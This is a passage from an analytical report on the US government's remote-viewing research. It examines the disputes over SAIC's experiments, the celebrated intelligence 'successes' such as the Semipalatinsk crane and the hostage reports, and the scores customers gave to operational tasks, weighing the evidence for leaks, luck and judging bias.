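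The two kinds of research also differed in the conditions under which the ability appeared to work. Ganzfeld researchers put people into a mildly altered state, while the remote viewers stayed in a normal one. Ganzfeld researchers got their best results when people judged their own impressions, but the remote viewing researchers preferred an outside judge. Only video clips produced an effect in the Princeton Ganzfeld experiments, while only photographs did in SAIC's Experiment 1. If both groups had been measuring the same ability, Hyman would have expected it to work under the same conditions.

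#### No positive theory

Hyman complained that parapsychologists had no theory specifying when remote viewing should work and when it should fail, so they could count almost any departure from chance as a success. His example was the decline effect, a fall in scores during an experiment. J. B. Rhine, who made card guessing a laboratory science in the 1930s, had treated it as a sign of psychic ability. Later researchers looked for a decline within a session, across an experiment or from one experiment to the next. If they found no decline but the overall score was high, they still claimed success.

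Hyman had met the same habit when he analyzed the Princeton data. He found that people scored above chance only when a picture had already been used as a target, and he suspected a fault in how the laboratory picked its targets. Daryl Bem, the psychologist who had co-written the paper on those experiments, took the pattern as another peculiarity of psychic ability, an explanation he could always give because no theory of psychic ability ruled it out.

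In astronomy, by contrast, an anomaly is exact. Urbain Le Verrier corrected the errors in the calculated orbit of Uranus, then worked out how far the planet still strayed from its predicted path. He used that difference to predict where another planet would be, and astronomers found Neptune close to the spot. Researchers cannot make a comparable prediction from an average rank of 2.67.

Utts answered in a short reply, which Mumford and colleagues printed after the two reports. She wrote that science often establishes an effect before anyone can explain it, and that people accepted that memory exists long before brain researchers had any idea how it works. Hyman had also objected that parapsychology, unlike physics or psychology, has no experiment that teachers can give students and be confident will work. Utts replied that the same is true of aspirin and heart attacks. The trial that established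 the link needed more than 22,000 men, and would have missed the effect with a tenth as many. She suggested the Ganzfeld as the experiment Hyman wanted, provided the students had time for several hundred sessions, and said she knew of no sceptic who had tried one on that scale.

Utts was right that a small effect is still an effect, and that a student's failure to find it in 20 sessions would mean very little. Her comparison with aspirin works less well when the question is what caused the effect. When researchers assign people at random to take aspirin or a dummy pill, the pill is the only systematic difference between the groups, so they can attribute the effect to the aspirin. May's team chose targets at random, so its results showed that information about the targets had reached the rankings, but not how it got there.

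She also disputed Hyman's claim that each generation of parapsychologists discards the evidence of the previous one. She pointed out that the Ganzfeld experiments grew out of earlier work on dreams, and their automated version out of criticisms of the first experiments. The field also had little funding. She cited an estimate that everything spent on parapsychology since 1882 would pay for less than two months of ordinary psychological research in the United States.

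#### One judge

Hyman's most practical objection was that May himself had ranked the responses in all of the remote viewing experiments. May defended this by saying that he knew the viewers' habits and could correctly interpret words a stranger would misread, such as "bridge" from a viewer who tended to say it for anything on water.

That may well be true, but May could have written down such habits and given the notes to somebody else. Instead, he judged every success himself, while also directing the project, working with its staff and hoping it would succeed. He could have been honest and still have picked up something about the targets without noticing. Hyman added that a judge should not know which viewer produced a response, though May considered that knowledge his advantage.

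Using the same judge throughout also weakened the argument from repetition. May judged all six experiments, so any bias he had could have carried over from one to the next. Using a different judge for each experiment would have provided six chances for a judge's bias to become apparent or disappear.

Utts and Hyman agreed that independent judges should rank the SAIC responses again. Her report advised against looking for further proof, but Hyman wrote that they both wanted the new rankings before anything else happened. Utts said in her reply that she basically concurred with his assessment, apart from three points about the scientific status of parapsychology, none of which concerned the judge. New rankings would have required no new sessions. They would have shown whether the responses contained enough information for strangers to match them to the targets, or whether only May could do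 so, in which case the search for an explanation would have started with him.

### The dispute over Experiment One

Richard Wiseman, a psychologist at the University of Hertfordshire, wanted to repeat the SAIC work and in February 1996 asked May for help. He chose Experiment One as his model because Utts had endorsed it in detail and a journal had published it. May answered his questions at length. *Experiment One of the SAIC Remote Viewing Program* (Wiseman and Milton, 1998) reports what he and Julie Milton, of the University of Edinburgh, found when they tried to establish what the SAIC team had done.

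In the experiment, staff at SAIC in Menlo Park picked the targets and mailed them to Nevin Lantz in Pennsylvania. At an agreed time, Lantz either looked at a target for about 15 minutes or left it sealed on his desk, while the viewer wrote and drew a response at home. The viewer faxed the response to Lantz, who then mailed the viewer the target. The viewer mailed the original response to SAIC, where a staff member removed the name and date before May judged it.

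If the person who picked the targets also handled the responses, smudges or other small marks could have guided May without his realising it. So Wiseman asked who had done what. He ended up with five accounts:

| Account | Who picked the targets | Who handled the responses |
|---|---|---|
| The team's published paper (1994) | Luke | Luke |
| May's memory | Luke | Luke |
| The team's first joint account | Luke, DeGraff, Macgowan | DeGraff |
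| The team's second joint account | DeGraff, Macgowan | Luke |
| The team's third joint account (1997) | DeGraff, Macgowan, a student assistant | Luke |

May had interviewed his colleagues on videotape for the last version and considered it the most reliable. If it is correct, nobody at SAIC who knew a target handled the responses before May judged them. May also changed his account of his own part. At first he said he had judged copies of the original responses, which viewers might have touched after learning the target. Later he said he had used the faxes, which viewers had sent before learning it. That rules out marks left by the viewers, but the faxes had gone to Lantz, who had looked at the target in half of the sessions and could have left marks of his own. Those sessions did not score noticeably better than the ones in which the target stayed sealed, so Wiseman and Milton doubted that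 Lantz had given anything away. May also said Luke had compared the originals with the faxes to check for changes, which is puzzling because there was little reason to check the originals if May judged from the faxes.

Even on the most favourable account, two possible leaks remained, one of them through ordinary contact between colleagues. Utts had written that only Lantz and the viewers knew the right answers and that none of them had contact with the judge. But SAIC staff had picked the targets, and they worked a few metres from May's office and often saw him, though they had agreed not to discuss the experiment. Wiseman and Milton suggested that a colleague who knew that certain pictures had come up unusually often might still have ended up talking about those subjects with him.

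The other possible leak came from the order of judging, because May judged the responses in random order, about ten at a time. Wiseman and Milton explain the danger with an imaginary case, based on an argument that J. E. Kennedy published in 1979. A viewer learns that the first target was a waterfall, keeps thinking about it and draws a waterfall in the next session. If the judge sees that drawing before he judges the first session, he has a hint that the first target was a waterfall. Judging the sessions in their original order removes the problem.

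Experiment One had an effect size of 0.124, so a small leak of either kind could have produced it. If May had the right answer in some sessions and the results of the rest were random, he would have needed it in about 18 sessions out of 200. But Wiseman and Milton could not show that he got it even once. They also said that the experiment was "not badly conducted" compared with many others of its kind, and that it had attracted so much scrutiny only because of the strong public claims made for it.

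May published a reply. According to Wiseman and Milton's 1999 answer, he stood by the final account and argued that any leak should have helped with the video clips as much as with the photographs. He said the viewers' responses had been clear enough to judge without subtle hints. He also cited earlier studies in which people had failed to use cues that experimenters had planted.

Wiseman and Milton answered that a leak could easily have favoured photographs, because anyone who opened an envelope could see a photograph, while the clips were on unlabelled videotapes. In one of the studies May cited, most people did ignore the planted cues, but 5 of the 96 used them and got 89 percent right, where chance would give 50 percent. May had produced no records to support the last of the five accounts.

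The difference between the results for photographs and clips may have been luck, so neither side's argument about it settles much. The incomplete records are a more serious problem. Utts concluded that the experiment met all eight conditions, but she relied partly on May's memory of procedures that nobody had written down. May also later contradicted her account of his contact with Lantz, saying that the two men met about three times a year.

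The dispute over Experiment One does not invalidate the SAIC results as a whole. That experiment contributed only about a quarter of the total effect, and excluding it raises the effect size to about 0.32. Experiment 10 matters much more, and May cited it in his defence because it had confirmed predictions made after Experiment One. Wiseman and Milton replied that nobody had examined it as closely, and that its published description was too brief to rule out leaks.

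### AIR's ruling and later research

AIR had made its decision in September 1995, before any of this came out. Where Utts and Hyman could not agree, the other panel members were to decide who had the stronger case. Mumford and colleagues accepted that hits had occurred more often than chance would predict, but found that no one had convincingly shown that a paranormal ability was responsible or had explained how one would work.

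Their main reason was that nearly all the significant results came from the same viewers, judge, set of targets and scoring, so nobody could tell which of these had produced the effect. They even pointed out that the judge, rather than the viewers, might be psychic. They thought this unlikely, but only using a different judge could rule it out.

The evaluators sided with Utts on one point of principle, that scientists may reasonably study an effect that appears only rarely and under certain conditions. But they left out the Ganzfeld experiments because the CIA had asked about the government's program, not parapsychology in general, so they never weighed most of the outside support for Utts's case. Hyman's main objection, the lack of independent replication, did not depend on outside evidence. The narrow scope therefore favoured him, although the judge and the missing records would have been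 a problem under any scope.

Later research has not filled the gap in the SAIC evidence. Milton's 1997 meta-analysis statistically combined 78 published experiments in which people in a normal state of mind described hidden targets. According to Wiseman and Milton, the experimenters reported, on average, just over half of the desirable safeguards, so an effect size similar to SAIC's could reflect similar weaknesses. Work on the subject has continued, and the listing for Hyman's *Evaluation of a Program on Anomalous Mental Phenomena* (1996) includes a 2023 follow-up to the CIA experiments by Álex Escolà-Gascón.

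A new experiment can test whether remote viewing happens under its own conditions, but it cannot settle how information about the targets of the early 1990s got into May's rankings. The closest to a direct test is still the one Utts and Hyman agreed on. For Experiment One, two referees of Wiseman and Milton's paper suggested that someone who doesn't know the targets copy the viewers' drawings onto clean sheets, leaving out any smudges, and that a new judge rank the copies, taking them in the order the viewers made the drawings.

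## The famous successes and what single cases can show

The program's best-known successes came from intelligence work, which had no judges or decoys. Supporters most often cite a case from July 1974, when Pat Price's drawing of a secret Soviet site showed a huge crane on rails. The CIA already had photographs of a similar crane there.

### The crane at Semipalatinsk

The site lay in the Soviet nuclear testing area near Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. American analysts called it Unidentified Research and Development Facility 3, or URDF-3, because they didn't know what it was for. Before the sessions, Kress set a test by picking two features from the photographs, the tall crane and four structures that looked like oil derricks. If Price described them, Kress would tell him the secret and ask for more.

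By Kress's account, Price received only the coordinates, an approximate location on a map, and the information that this was a Soviet test site. The tapes contain somewhat more. A nuclear analyst at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory went through them in detail: Stillman (1975), in *An Analysis of a Remote-Viewing Experiment of URDF-3*, noted everything that Targ and Puthoff had told Price. On 9 July they showed him the place on several maps, called it a scientific military research and test area, and put it 25 to 30 miles south-west of the Irtysh River. (Finding a reviewer had taken some effort. One group refused because the idea was nonsense, Puthoff recalls, and another because it might be demonic.)

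Price first described low buildings partly dug into the ground, which Stillman considered an almost perfect first impression of the place, but Price never returned to them. He moved on to a man in a peculiar helmet, the Soviet space program, a 500-foot antenna, an outdoor pool and a grid of telephone poles ringed with trees. The site had no such antenna, pool or poles. In the afternoon he also described low trucks and a gantry crane, which stands on legs and straddles its load.

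At 5:25 that evening Puthoff telephoned Price, asked him to draw the crane as exactly as possible, and told him it was the top priority. The next morning Price said he had seen a man walk past one of the crane's wheels and realised it was much bigger than he had thought. He also described rails set too wide apart for a railway. Stillman found one of that day's sketches "remarkably close in detail" to the real crane. He could think of only two explanations, that Price had seen it by remote viewing or that somebody who knew the site had told him what to draw.

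Kress later quoted those two alternatives. But Stillman judged the whole experiment unsuccessful, even though he had wanted remote viewing to work. The real crane ran above an underground building. Price described it as serving a building above ground, which he gave three storeys and later five. A crane 150 feet tall could not enter a building 50 feet tall, so he added two smaller cranes inside. He also drew a dome and a group of silos that weren't there. On the third day Targ and Puthoff showed him a sketch of the actual site and asked whether four structures on it might be the top of something underground. He said there was "nothing subterranean" in that area.

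Price did not mention the derricks either. Kress and his branch chief dropped the requirement that he do so because the crane had impressed them so much. When Kress finally asked about the derricks, Price closed his eyes for a few seconds and said they weren't there any more. Reconnaissance a few weeks later showed that two of the four were partly dismantled, but all four were still visible.

#### The telephone calls

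SRI's report to the CIA, which Puthoff quotes, described the crane drawing as double-blind and said that this ruled out cueing. Puthoff's evening call makes that hard to accept. He may have chosen the crane himself because it was the most distinctive thing Price had mentioned. However, the critic ersby (2017), who works through the declassified files in *Pat Price's remote viewing of URDF-3, Semipalatinsk, USSR in 1974*, suspects that someone who knew the site had already told SRI which detail was right. SRI needed a success, since a CIA visitor had reported on 28 June that progress was disappointing. But ersby infers the conversation from Puthoff's call and cites no record of it.

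The second day provides better evidence of a leak. That afternoon an experimenter telephoned Price and told him to look west of the main building for something as large or as unique as the crane. Stillman took this as a hint about the derricks. Whoever chose those words seems to have known that the crane was real and that there was something else to find. Price had already described the crane's size and its rails. But the sketch that Stillman admired came after this call in his chronology, while Kress dates the drawing to the first night. The tape recorded only the experimenter's half of these conversations.

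The two sides also disagree about controls. According to SRI, the CIA's technical representative had asked other people to describe the site, and they did no better than chance. Kress mentions no such comparison and reports that sceptical colleagues dismissed Price's results as lucky guessing because there were no control experiments.

Puthoff makes one good point in the case's defence. This was the first Soviet target the CIA had officially given SRI, so it was not picked as the best of a long series. But popular accounts select from within the case, since Price made 30 sketches and they reproduce mainly the crane.

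Some accounts add a second hit, saying that Price described large steel spheres under construction before anyone in the United States knew about them. The spheres became public in May 1977, when a retired head of Air Force intelligence talked to the press. Kress mentioned "spherical tank sections" in an article that winter, the earliest reference that ersby could find. The surviving sketch is dated both 18 June and 18 July 1974, before and after the sessions, and the words "from prior" suggest that somebody redrew it. In 1986 SRI asked the CIA to return the original material, but the agency could find only Stillman's report.

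### McMoneagle's submarine and tank

According to the Federation of American Scientists, Joe McMoneagle, the best known of the Fort Meade viewers, says he left the program in 1984 with a Legion of Merit for information on 150 targets that no other source could provide. The award covered his last ten years in the Army, five of which he spent in signals intelligence. It is evidence that his superiors valued him, but it doesn't show how many targets he attempted or how much of what he said about the 150 was true.

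His most famous case concerns a Soviet submarine. In the Federation's version, the National Security Council staff asked in September 1979 about a submarine under construction. The viewer said that a very large new one, with 18 to 20 missile tubes and a flat area at the stern, would be launched in 100 days. About 120 days later there were reports of two submarines, one with 24 tubes and the other with 20 and a large flat deck.

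One set of Fort Meade transcripts seems to belong to this case, although censors removed the site's name. In *Grill Flame Project, Session Report, RV Sessions C-54 and C-55*, from the Army Intelligence and Security Command (INSCOM), the interviewer gave the location of a building to viewer number 1, the number used for McMoneagle. The viewer described a low building, something like a smokestack, and then fins that didn't belong to a rocket or a plane. "Yes, that's very good," the interviewer said. The viewer then described shark fins and water, and by the end he was describing "some kind of ship".

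The sequence is striking, but the approval the viewer heard at the word "fins" told him something about the target. He also had a strong feeling that the vessels were being modified there and had been built somewhere else, which doesn't fit a new submarine under construction. INSCOM's *Grill Flame Project, Session Report (C-47 & C-53)* covers two earlier attempts. In one, a round building that may have been 3,300 metres from the target caught the viewer's attention, and in the other he couldn't focus. Two later sessions apparently concerned the same place. By then, according to INSCOM's *Grill Flame, Project Session Report, Remote Viewing (RV) Sessions C-65 and C-66*, the viewer worried that he was fantasizing because he knew what the target was.

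The records are more complete for another popular example, the prototype American tank that McMoneagle is supposed to have seen inside a closed aircraft hangar in September 1980. Paul Smith, a fellow viewer, wrote that the sketches "were unmistakably of a tracked armored vehicle". But ersby (2017), in *Joe McMoneagle and the Abrams M1 tank*, read the transcript and found no mention of a tank. McMoneagle described a vehicle for several people and said he didn't know what it was. His sketches of a cramped interior lined with buttons and screens do suggest a tank, but ersby didn't think the exterior sketches did.

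The session was one of 24 in a project that mainly concerned a foreign tank facility, and McMoneagle had already drawn tanks for the project in May and June. His interviewer that day was probably another viewer who had worked from a photograph of a tank. The unit was still delighted, and in 1983 it showed the session to Vice President George Bush.

McMoneagle told the Miami Herald that what the CIA has declassified "is garbage" and that the successes are still secret. Some may be, but the declassified papers include the tank session, which the unit itself had chosen to show the Vice President.

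### The hostage viewings, counted

On 4 November 1979 Iranian students occupied the American embassy in Tehran and held 52 people for 444 days. The Fort Meade viewers produced 202 reports on the hostages and where they were. In March 1980 the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Interim Evaluation, Grill Flame Project* warned that decisions based only on these reports would be "extremely risky", and postponed the final scoring until the hostages could be interviewed.

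Lieutenant Colonel Roderick Lenahan of the Joint Staff did that scoring in February 1981 for the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Grill Flame Evaluation* (1981), using the freed hostages' debriefings. A month later, Murray Watt, who managed the viewers, used Lenahan's comments to re-score the reports for INSCOM's *Grill Flame Evaluation in Support of Iranian Hostage Situation* (1981).

| Rating | Joint Staff | Army unit |
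|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 26 |
| Partly or possibly correct | 59 | 37 |
| Inconclusive | 16 | 61 |
| Wrong | 112 | 76 |
| Procedural failure | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 202 | 202 |

Watt wrote that the Joint Staff had found some correlation in 37 percent of the reports and his Army unit in 45 percent. Both percentages leave out the inconclusive reports and the procedural failures. The Army unit found slightly fewer reports with anything right in them, 63 against the Joint Staff's 66. Its percentage was higher because it moved so many wrong reports into the inconclusive category, which removed them from the total.

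Watt fairly complained that Lenahan's ratings were inconsistent, because he rated reports partial or inconclusive when viewers had correctly said that a building held no hostages. Those reports should count as correct, but they may be weak evidence, since someone who said "no hostages" every time would often be right if most of the buildings held none. Watt also admitted that it was "very dangerous" for his office to grade its own work.

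Lenahan conceded that the viewers could not avoid the news coverage. He also described a small test in which his office knew where a person was and what he was doing, but the project manager did not. The test produced two reports, which nobody could interpret accurately until they knew the answer. The reports then seemed to fit better. Lenahan meant this as a reason not to dismiss the program too quickly, but it is at least as good a reason to distrust any match people find after learning the answer.

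Several well-known stories come from these 14 months. On 24 April 1980, as American forces flew into Iran to attempt a rescue, two viewers described a raid or an attacking force. But *Remote viewing the Iranian Hostage Crisis 1979-81* (ersby, 2022) points out that the viewers knew about the rescue plan. The Americans also withdrew before fighting anyone. McMoneagle recalls being summoned at four o'clock on the first morning to pick out the hostages from more than a hundred photographs. No such session appears in the declassified lists, and Washington already knew who worked at the embassy.

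In July 1980 Keith Harary, a viewer at SRI, described a sick man who had damage to one side of his body and would soon be on a plane. The target was Richard Queen, a hostage with multiple sclerosis, whom Iran released that month. Harary later noted that the news had already mentioned Queen's lame shoulder, and that it made sense to consider news coverage as an explanation before a paranormal one.

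### Why striking matches pile up

Suppose that one report in fifty matches its target impressively by luck. An archive of 500 reports would then contain about ten impressive matches, and the chance of it containing none would be less than one in 20,000. A writer who described only those ten could describe each accurately and still mislead readers. The one-in-fifty rate is invented, but the program's actual archive is larger than 500 reports. The Federation counts several hundred intelligence projects and thousands of sessions, but lists only about a dozen reported successes. Those include the searches for General James Dozier, whom Italian police apparently found without psychic help, and for North Korean plutonium, which nobody found.

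A single report can also contain correct details by luck. If a viewer names 30 features and each has a one-in-ten chance of being at the site, about three will be there on average, and at least one will be there 96 times out of 100. Stillman suspected something like this when Price reported three gantry cranes at a site that had one.

People can also change what counts as the target after seeing the description. In 1973 a CIA officer gave SRI the coordinates of a holiday property in the eastern United States, and Price and another viewer both described something like a military base. That looked like a miss until the officer drove there and found a secret government installation a few miles away. SRI's later report named the installation as the target. Kress adds that Price supplied the site's codename and a list of its projects, which would be much harder to explain by luck, though he got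 the names of the staff wrong. The detailed evaluation was still secret when Puthoff wrote about the case in 1996.

None of this proves that the good matches were luck, because a viewer with a real ability that worked one time in fifty would leave much the same archive. Telling luck from ability requires knowing how often luck alone produces a match that good, and that can't be worked out from the case files.

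### What a single case would need

A single case could still be good evidence, but it would need a sealed and dated copy of everything the viewer said and drew, made before anyone checked it, and a count of all attempts, including those on other targets. It would also need a blind judge and decoy sites, as in the laboratory, and a record of what the viewer and the interviewer knew beforehand.

| Case | Record made beforehand | Number of attempts | Blind comparison | Prior knowledge |
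|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crane | Tapes and sketches, many now lost; spheres doubtful | One site, four days, 30 sketches | No | Partly recorded; only one side of the calls taped |
| Submarine | Transcripts, with the site censored | At least four sessions, probably more | Unknown | Interviewer encouraged the viewer |
| Tank | Transcript and sketches | One of 24 sessions in the project | No sign of one | Viewer had already drawn tanks for the project |
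| Hostages | 202 written reports | Known | No | Heavy news coverage |

Kress came closest to a proper test when he chose the crane and the derricks in advance as the standard. Price got one of the two, and Kress then changed the standard. For a better check, Stillman could easily have been given the tapes and files on five Soviet facilities without being told which one Price had been describing.

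A lost aircraft would be the simplest case to score, because the distance between the viewer's stated position and the wreck can be measured. Jimmy Carter said in 1995 that during his presidency a woman with supposed psychic powers had given the latitude and longitude of a plane lost in Zaire, and that satellites then found it there. The Federation, apparently describing the same crash, says the viewer's position was within several miles of the plane. A former president's word carries some weight, but without the original coordinates and the number of other positions people had suggested, nobody can work out how surprising the result was.

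Mumford and colleagues had another reason to doubt some of the celebrated hits, because viewers told them that earlier managers had changed reports. More background information may therefore have gone into the successes than the published stories suggest. Puthoff objects that the AIR review covered only a small fragment of the program, and its evidence on operations did come from the last years. The older cases therefore have to be judged on their own documents, many of which are missing or censored. Mörck (2026), a reviewer who finds the evidence for psychic phenomena convincing, went through a 715-page collection of the operational files and still judged that the "actual success rate is uncertain".

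That collection's editors, including Edwin May, argue that 17 of the 19 agencies that tried the viewers returned with more tasks. Mörck was not persuaded, because the editors themselves acknowledge that agencies generally turned to the viewers as a last resort. An agency with no other leads might well ask again even if the last answer had been wrong.

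## Use in intelligence work: forty scored tasks and eleven interviews

In 1994 the program office began asking its customers to score each viewer's report for accuracy and value. Military organisations had submitted more than 200 taskings since 1986, but before then no customer had scored the reports, though a few had written comments. By 1 May 1995 five organisations had scored the reports on 40 tasks. A government analyst compiled the results in *Star Gate Operational Tasking and Evaluation*, and Mumford and colleagues included them as an appendix to the AIR review. In July and August 1995 AIR also interviewed eleven people: seven customer representatives, the last three viewers and the program's manager. The scores and interviews helped persuade AIR that remote viewing had "no real value for intelligence operations at present".

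### How customers scored the reports

A customer described its problem to the manager, who told the viewers as little about it as possible. The only instruction on one task sheet, dated 18 July 1994, was to "access and describe target" by four o'clock that afternoon. The viewers did know which organisation had sent the task. Two or three viewers usually worked on each task, and each report received its own scores.

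The office that produced the reports also collected the scores. In April 1995 it sent some viewers' material to a joint task force in Alameda, California. In the covering letter, the Defense Intelligence Agency's *STAR GATE project (95-288-0)* (1995), the staff asked the task force to fill in a feedback sheet and said they looked forward to working with it again. Customers could ignore such requests, so the 40 scored tasks come only from customers who chose to respond.

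Both scales came from a DIA manual. The table shows what each score meant and how often the raters gave it.

| Score | Accuracy | Reports | Value | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes (true) | 13 | Major significance | 0 |
| 2 | May be true | 28 | High value | 12 |
| 3 | Possibly true | 26 | Of value | 38 |
| 4 | No | 8 | Low value | 40 |
| 5 | Possibly not true | 18 | No value | 10 |
| 6 | Unsure | 4 | | |

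These counts come from the individual entries, and the compiler's own tallies differ by one or two. Two more reports scored 1.5 for accuracy, which brings the total to 99 accuracy scores, with an average of 3.0. The 100 value scores average 3.5.

A supporter of the program could cite these figures in its favor. About 70 percent of the accuracy scores lean towards "true". Half of the value scores are 3 or better, and the manual puts most of the Defense Department's reporting from human sources at 3. To earn the top value score of 1, a report had to do something like influence national policy or give unique warning of a foreign attack. Few ordinary reports do either, so the absence of any 1s, which the compiler stressed, is weak evidence against the program.

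The accuracy scores are weak evidence of whether the viewers were right. Only 21 of the 99 are a plain yes or no. A rater could fairly answer "possibly true" to almost any plausible statement about a suspect whose movements nobody knows. The raters also had no instructions on how much of a report had to be correct, so one could give a 2 for a single good sentence while another could require nine-tenths of the page to be correct.

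Some pairs of accuracy and value scores are odd. One report got "No" for accuracy and "Of value" for value, and another got "Unsure" and "High value". Raters marked 22 reports as possibly untrue or couldn't judge their accuracy, yet they rated 20 of those above "No value".

A deeper problem with asking for both scores is that the accuracy scores are most trustworthy where the value scores are least meaningful. An organisation can confirm a report of a ship's position only if it knows where the ship is, and then it has little use for the report.

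The three viewers had similar average accuracy scores of 2.9, 2.9 and 3.1, but their reports on the same target often scored differently. In 15 of the 39 tasks with accuracy scores, the raters gave one viewer 3 or better and another 4 or worse. A customer who didn't already know the answer would have had no way to choose between the reports.

### Why the five organisations gave different scores

The compiler replaced the organisations' names with letters.

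| Organisation | What it asked about | Tasks | Average accuracy | Average value | Who scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Places its own staff had visited, as a trial | 5 | 2.4 | 2.9 | The staff who had been the beacons |
| B | Meetings, people and ships | 7 | 4.1 | 4.0 | A group of four, mostly sceptical |
| C | People, places and ships | 19 | 2.9 | 3.5 | Sceptical analysts under a believer |
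| D | North Korea | 5 | 1.9 | 3.2 | Not interviewed |
| E | One espionage suspect | 4 | 4.3 | 3.8 | The unit working on the case |

#### Organisation A and the prisoner's cat

Organisation A looked for missing military personnel and wanted to know whether viewers could find someone who had no radio. Its staff acted as beacons at various sites, and each then scored the reports about his or her own site.

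Document 244, from June 1994, shows how this affected the scores. The site was a prison. The third viewer described a warm, crowded place where serious-looking people in casual clothes walked down a narrow "ramp" and "lots of animals" sat outside. The viewer also described an isolated area with low, rolling green hills and several small structures.

The rater matched nearly every line of the report to something at the prison. Prisoners were moving back and forth between the buildings, they dressed casually and looked serious, and the day had been warm. One prisoner was feeding a cat by the fence, though the rater admitted that the area didn't have many animals. The green hills and small structures were there too. The rater gave the report 1 for accuracy and 2 for value.

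In the comments the compiler quotes, the viewer never mentions a prison, guards, cells or a fence. The description suits a summer camp at least as well, and the animals would suit a farm better. A judge who had never seen the site and had to choose between photographs of a prison, a camp, a farm and a fairground would have had little reason to pick the prison. The beacon didn't have to make that choice, and someone who has spent part of a day at a place can remember a small detail, such as a cat, that fits the description.

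The other two viewers described the same prison. One's report scored 2 for accuracy and 3 for value. The other's scored 4 and 5, which meant it was wrong and worthless.

When AIR asked them, all four of Organisation A's raters agreed that someone who didn't know the site would have given lower scores. Some of them had also explained misses by supposing that the viewer had seen something else the beacon did that day, which gives a report several more chances to be right. The value scores from these trials mean even less. Organisation A gave seven of the twelve 2s for value, a mark reserved for the best or first report on an important topic, but the rater already knew the answer in all seven cases.

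In the last trial the viewers had to give map coordinates, which leave no room for interpretation. The beacon had gone to a park near the office. None of the viewers found it, and most of their positions were outside the area. One viewer chose another park nearby and described its trash cans and wooden steps, so the group would have sent a search party to the wrong park.

#### Organisation D and the news

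Organisation D gave the best accuracy scores, including five of the thirteen 1s. It asked about North Korea's military capabilities and leaders, and what those leaders would do next. The press was covering these subjects heavily at the time, so a viewer who read a newspaper could have unintentionally drawn much of the material from it. The compiler noted that these targets were also more specific than most, which may have helped, but we can't separate the two explanations using the scores.

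Organisation D's reports on a task of 6 July 1994 were scored twice, many months apart and probably by different people. This is the only check on whether two raters would agree. The compiler counted the two scorings as separate tasks, so the 40 tasks are really 39.

| Viewer | First accuracy score | Second accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |

The first rater thought the third viewer's report was the best and the first viewer's the worst. The second rater thought the first viewer's report was the best. Three reports are too few to measure how well the raters agree, but they give no reason to trust a difference of one or two points.

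Mumford and colleagues attribute the high scores of both A and D to the viewers' background knowledge. That explanation fits D but not A, which usually gave the viewers no information about the site. For A, the raters' own explanation is better.

#### Organisations B and C: sceptics and a believer

B and C were both joint task forces that sent the program the names of people and ships, yet B's accuracy scores were more than a point worse. The compiler suspected that differences in belief explained the gap. Most of B's raters doubted remote viewing. C's analysts did too, but the head of their branch believed in parapsychology and made the final decision on every score that went back to the program. The compiler was careful not to question anyone's honesty.

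Belief may not be the whole explanation, because B may have asked harder questions. B mostly asked about future events, such as the time and place of a meeting, while C mostly wanted descriptions. The head of C's analysts said that the viewers did better on the past than on the future.

He also didn't realise that the viewers knew what his organisation was and what it did, which made it much easier for them to guess correctly. The compiler gives the example of a unit that investigates money laundering. A viewer who tells that unit that the target "is involved in the financial transactions" will almost always be right.

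One viewer's report in the program's 1995 *Data Summaries* has the same quality, though it may not be one of those scored. The viewer placed the target near water and a pier, and linked him to a vessel, smuggling and an organisation run for profit. The viewer also said that the target was "a smuggler by trade", would move goods by ship in June, and might be caught as early as July. If the viewer knew that the customer hunted smugglers, only the dates added information or could have proved the report wrong.

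A defence of the scores depends mostly on Organisation C. Of the thirteen 1s for accuracy, the compiler discounted nine: the five from D because of the news coverage, three from A because the raters' comments didn't support them, and one from C whose rater had called the report vague but probably correct. The remaining four all came from C, and the believer had signed three of them. Only one of the four, from March 1994, also got a 2 for value, and the other two viewers on that task got middling scores.

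#### Organisation E and the missing money

Organisation E suspected someone of espionage and wanted to know whom he was meeting, where and why. It sent four tasks in a row, told the viewers a little more each time, and at one point gave them the suspect's name.

This came close to a fair test because the investigators didn't tell the viewers that the suspect was moving large sums of money. The investigators considered this their strongest evidence and expected it to be uppermost in his mind, but none of the reports mentioned it. The viewers' correct statements tended to be ones anyone might guess about a spy from the wording of the task.

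E's average accuracy rating of 4.3 makes its opinion look somewhat lower than it was, because the scale wrongly ranks "Possibly not true" and "Unsure" as worse than a flat "No". The compiler noticed this and found that correcting it hardly changed the overall average. But E's rater gave four 5s, two 6s and no 4s, so moving "No" to the bottom of the scale improves E's average to less than 4.

### The missing comparison

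Unlike the laboratory rankings, these scores have no chance level for comparison, because nobody knows what accuracy score a customer would have given to a report about something else.

The program could have tested fairly easily whether the viewers were contributing anything specific to the target. With every genuine report, the office could have sent a second one from an unrelated task for the same customer, without saying which was which. If both kinds had averaged 3.0, the viewers would have contributed nothing specific to the target. If the genuine reports had scored clearly higher, the office would have had evidence of real information, although it would still have had to rule out leaks and good guesses. Both reports would have had to come from tasks for the same customer, because a customer who usually asked about ships could easily spot an unrelated report about tanks.

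The compiler similarly recommended tasks whose answers somebody already knew, with several independent raters for each. He also suggested scoring every statement in a report as relevant, irrelevant or impossible to judge. Document 244 would have looked quite different if the viewer had lost a point each time for wrongly reporting an animal. But he doubted that more tests would settle anything, and compared the field to a religion, in which people either have faith or don't.

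The scores show that the customers had no good grounds for thinking the viewers succeeded, but showing that the viewers failed would require such a comparison.

Mumford and colleagues tried to fill part of this gap with laboratory results. Their best point is that the effect became weak or disappeared when May's team replaced the judge's general impression with a checklist of specific things that were or weren't in the picture. A customer looking for one crate on one ship needs that kind of detail. The laboratory judge had also worked with the viewers for years, while a drug analyst reading a first report had no such experience.

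Their other arguments from the laboratory are less convincing. They inferred that viewers would do badly with unfamiliar real-world targets from the fact that video clips had produced no effect in Experiment 1. But they also cited an analysis that suggested the opposite, and in Experiment 10 clips did as well as photographs. They also said that viewers in the field would get no feedback, which many parapsychologists think the ability requires. The manager did pass the customers' scores on to the viewers, although a score such as 3 for accuracy doesn't identify the target.

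### What the customers said

One of AIR's two scientists on the review panel conducted each interview from a fixed list of 12 to 16 questions, while a retired intelligence officer took notes. Someone from the CIA sat in when necessary. The customers' work ranged from counterintelligence and drug interdiction to search and rescue, but they had similar complaints. They said that the reports were vague, that they were right about general matters but wrong about particulars, and that different viewers contradicted each other.

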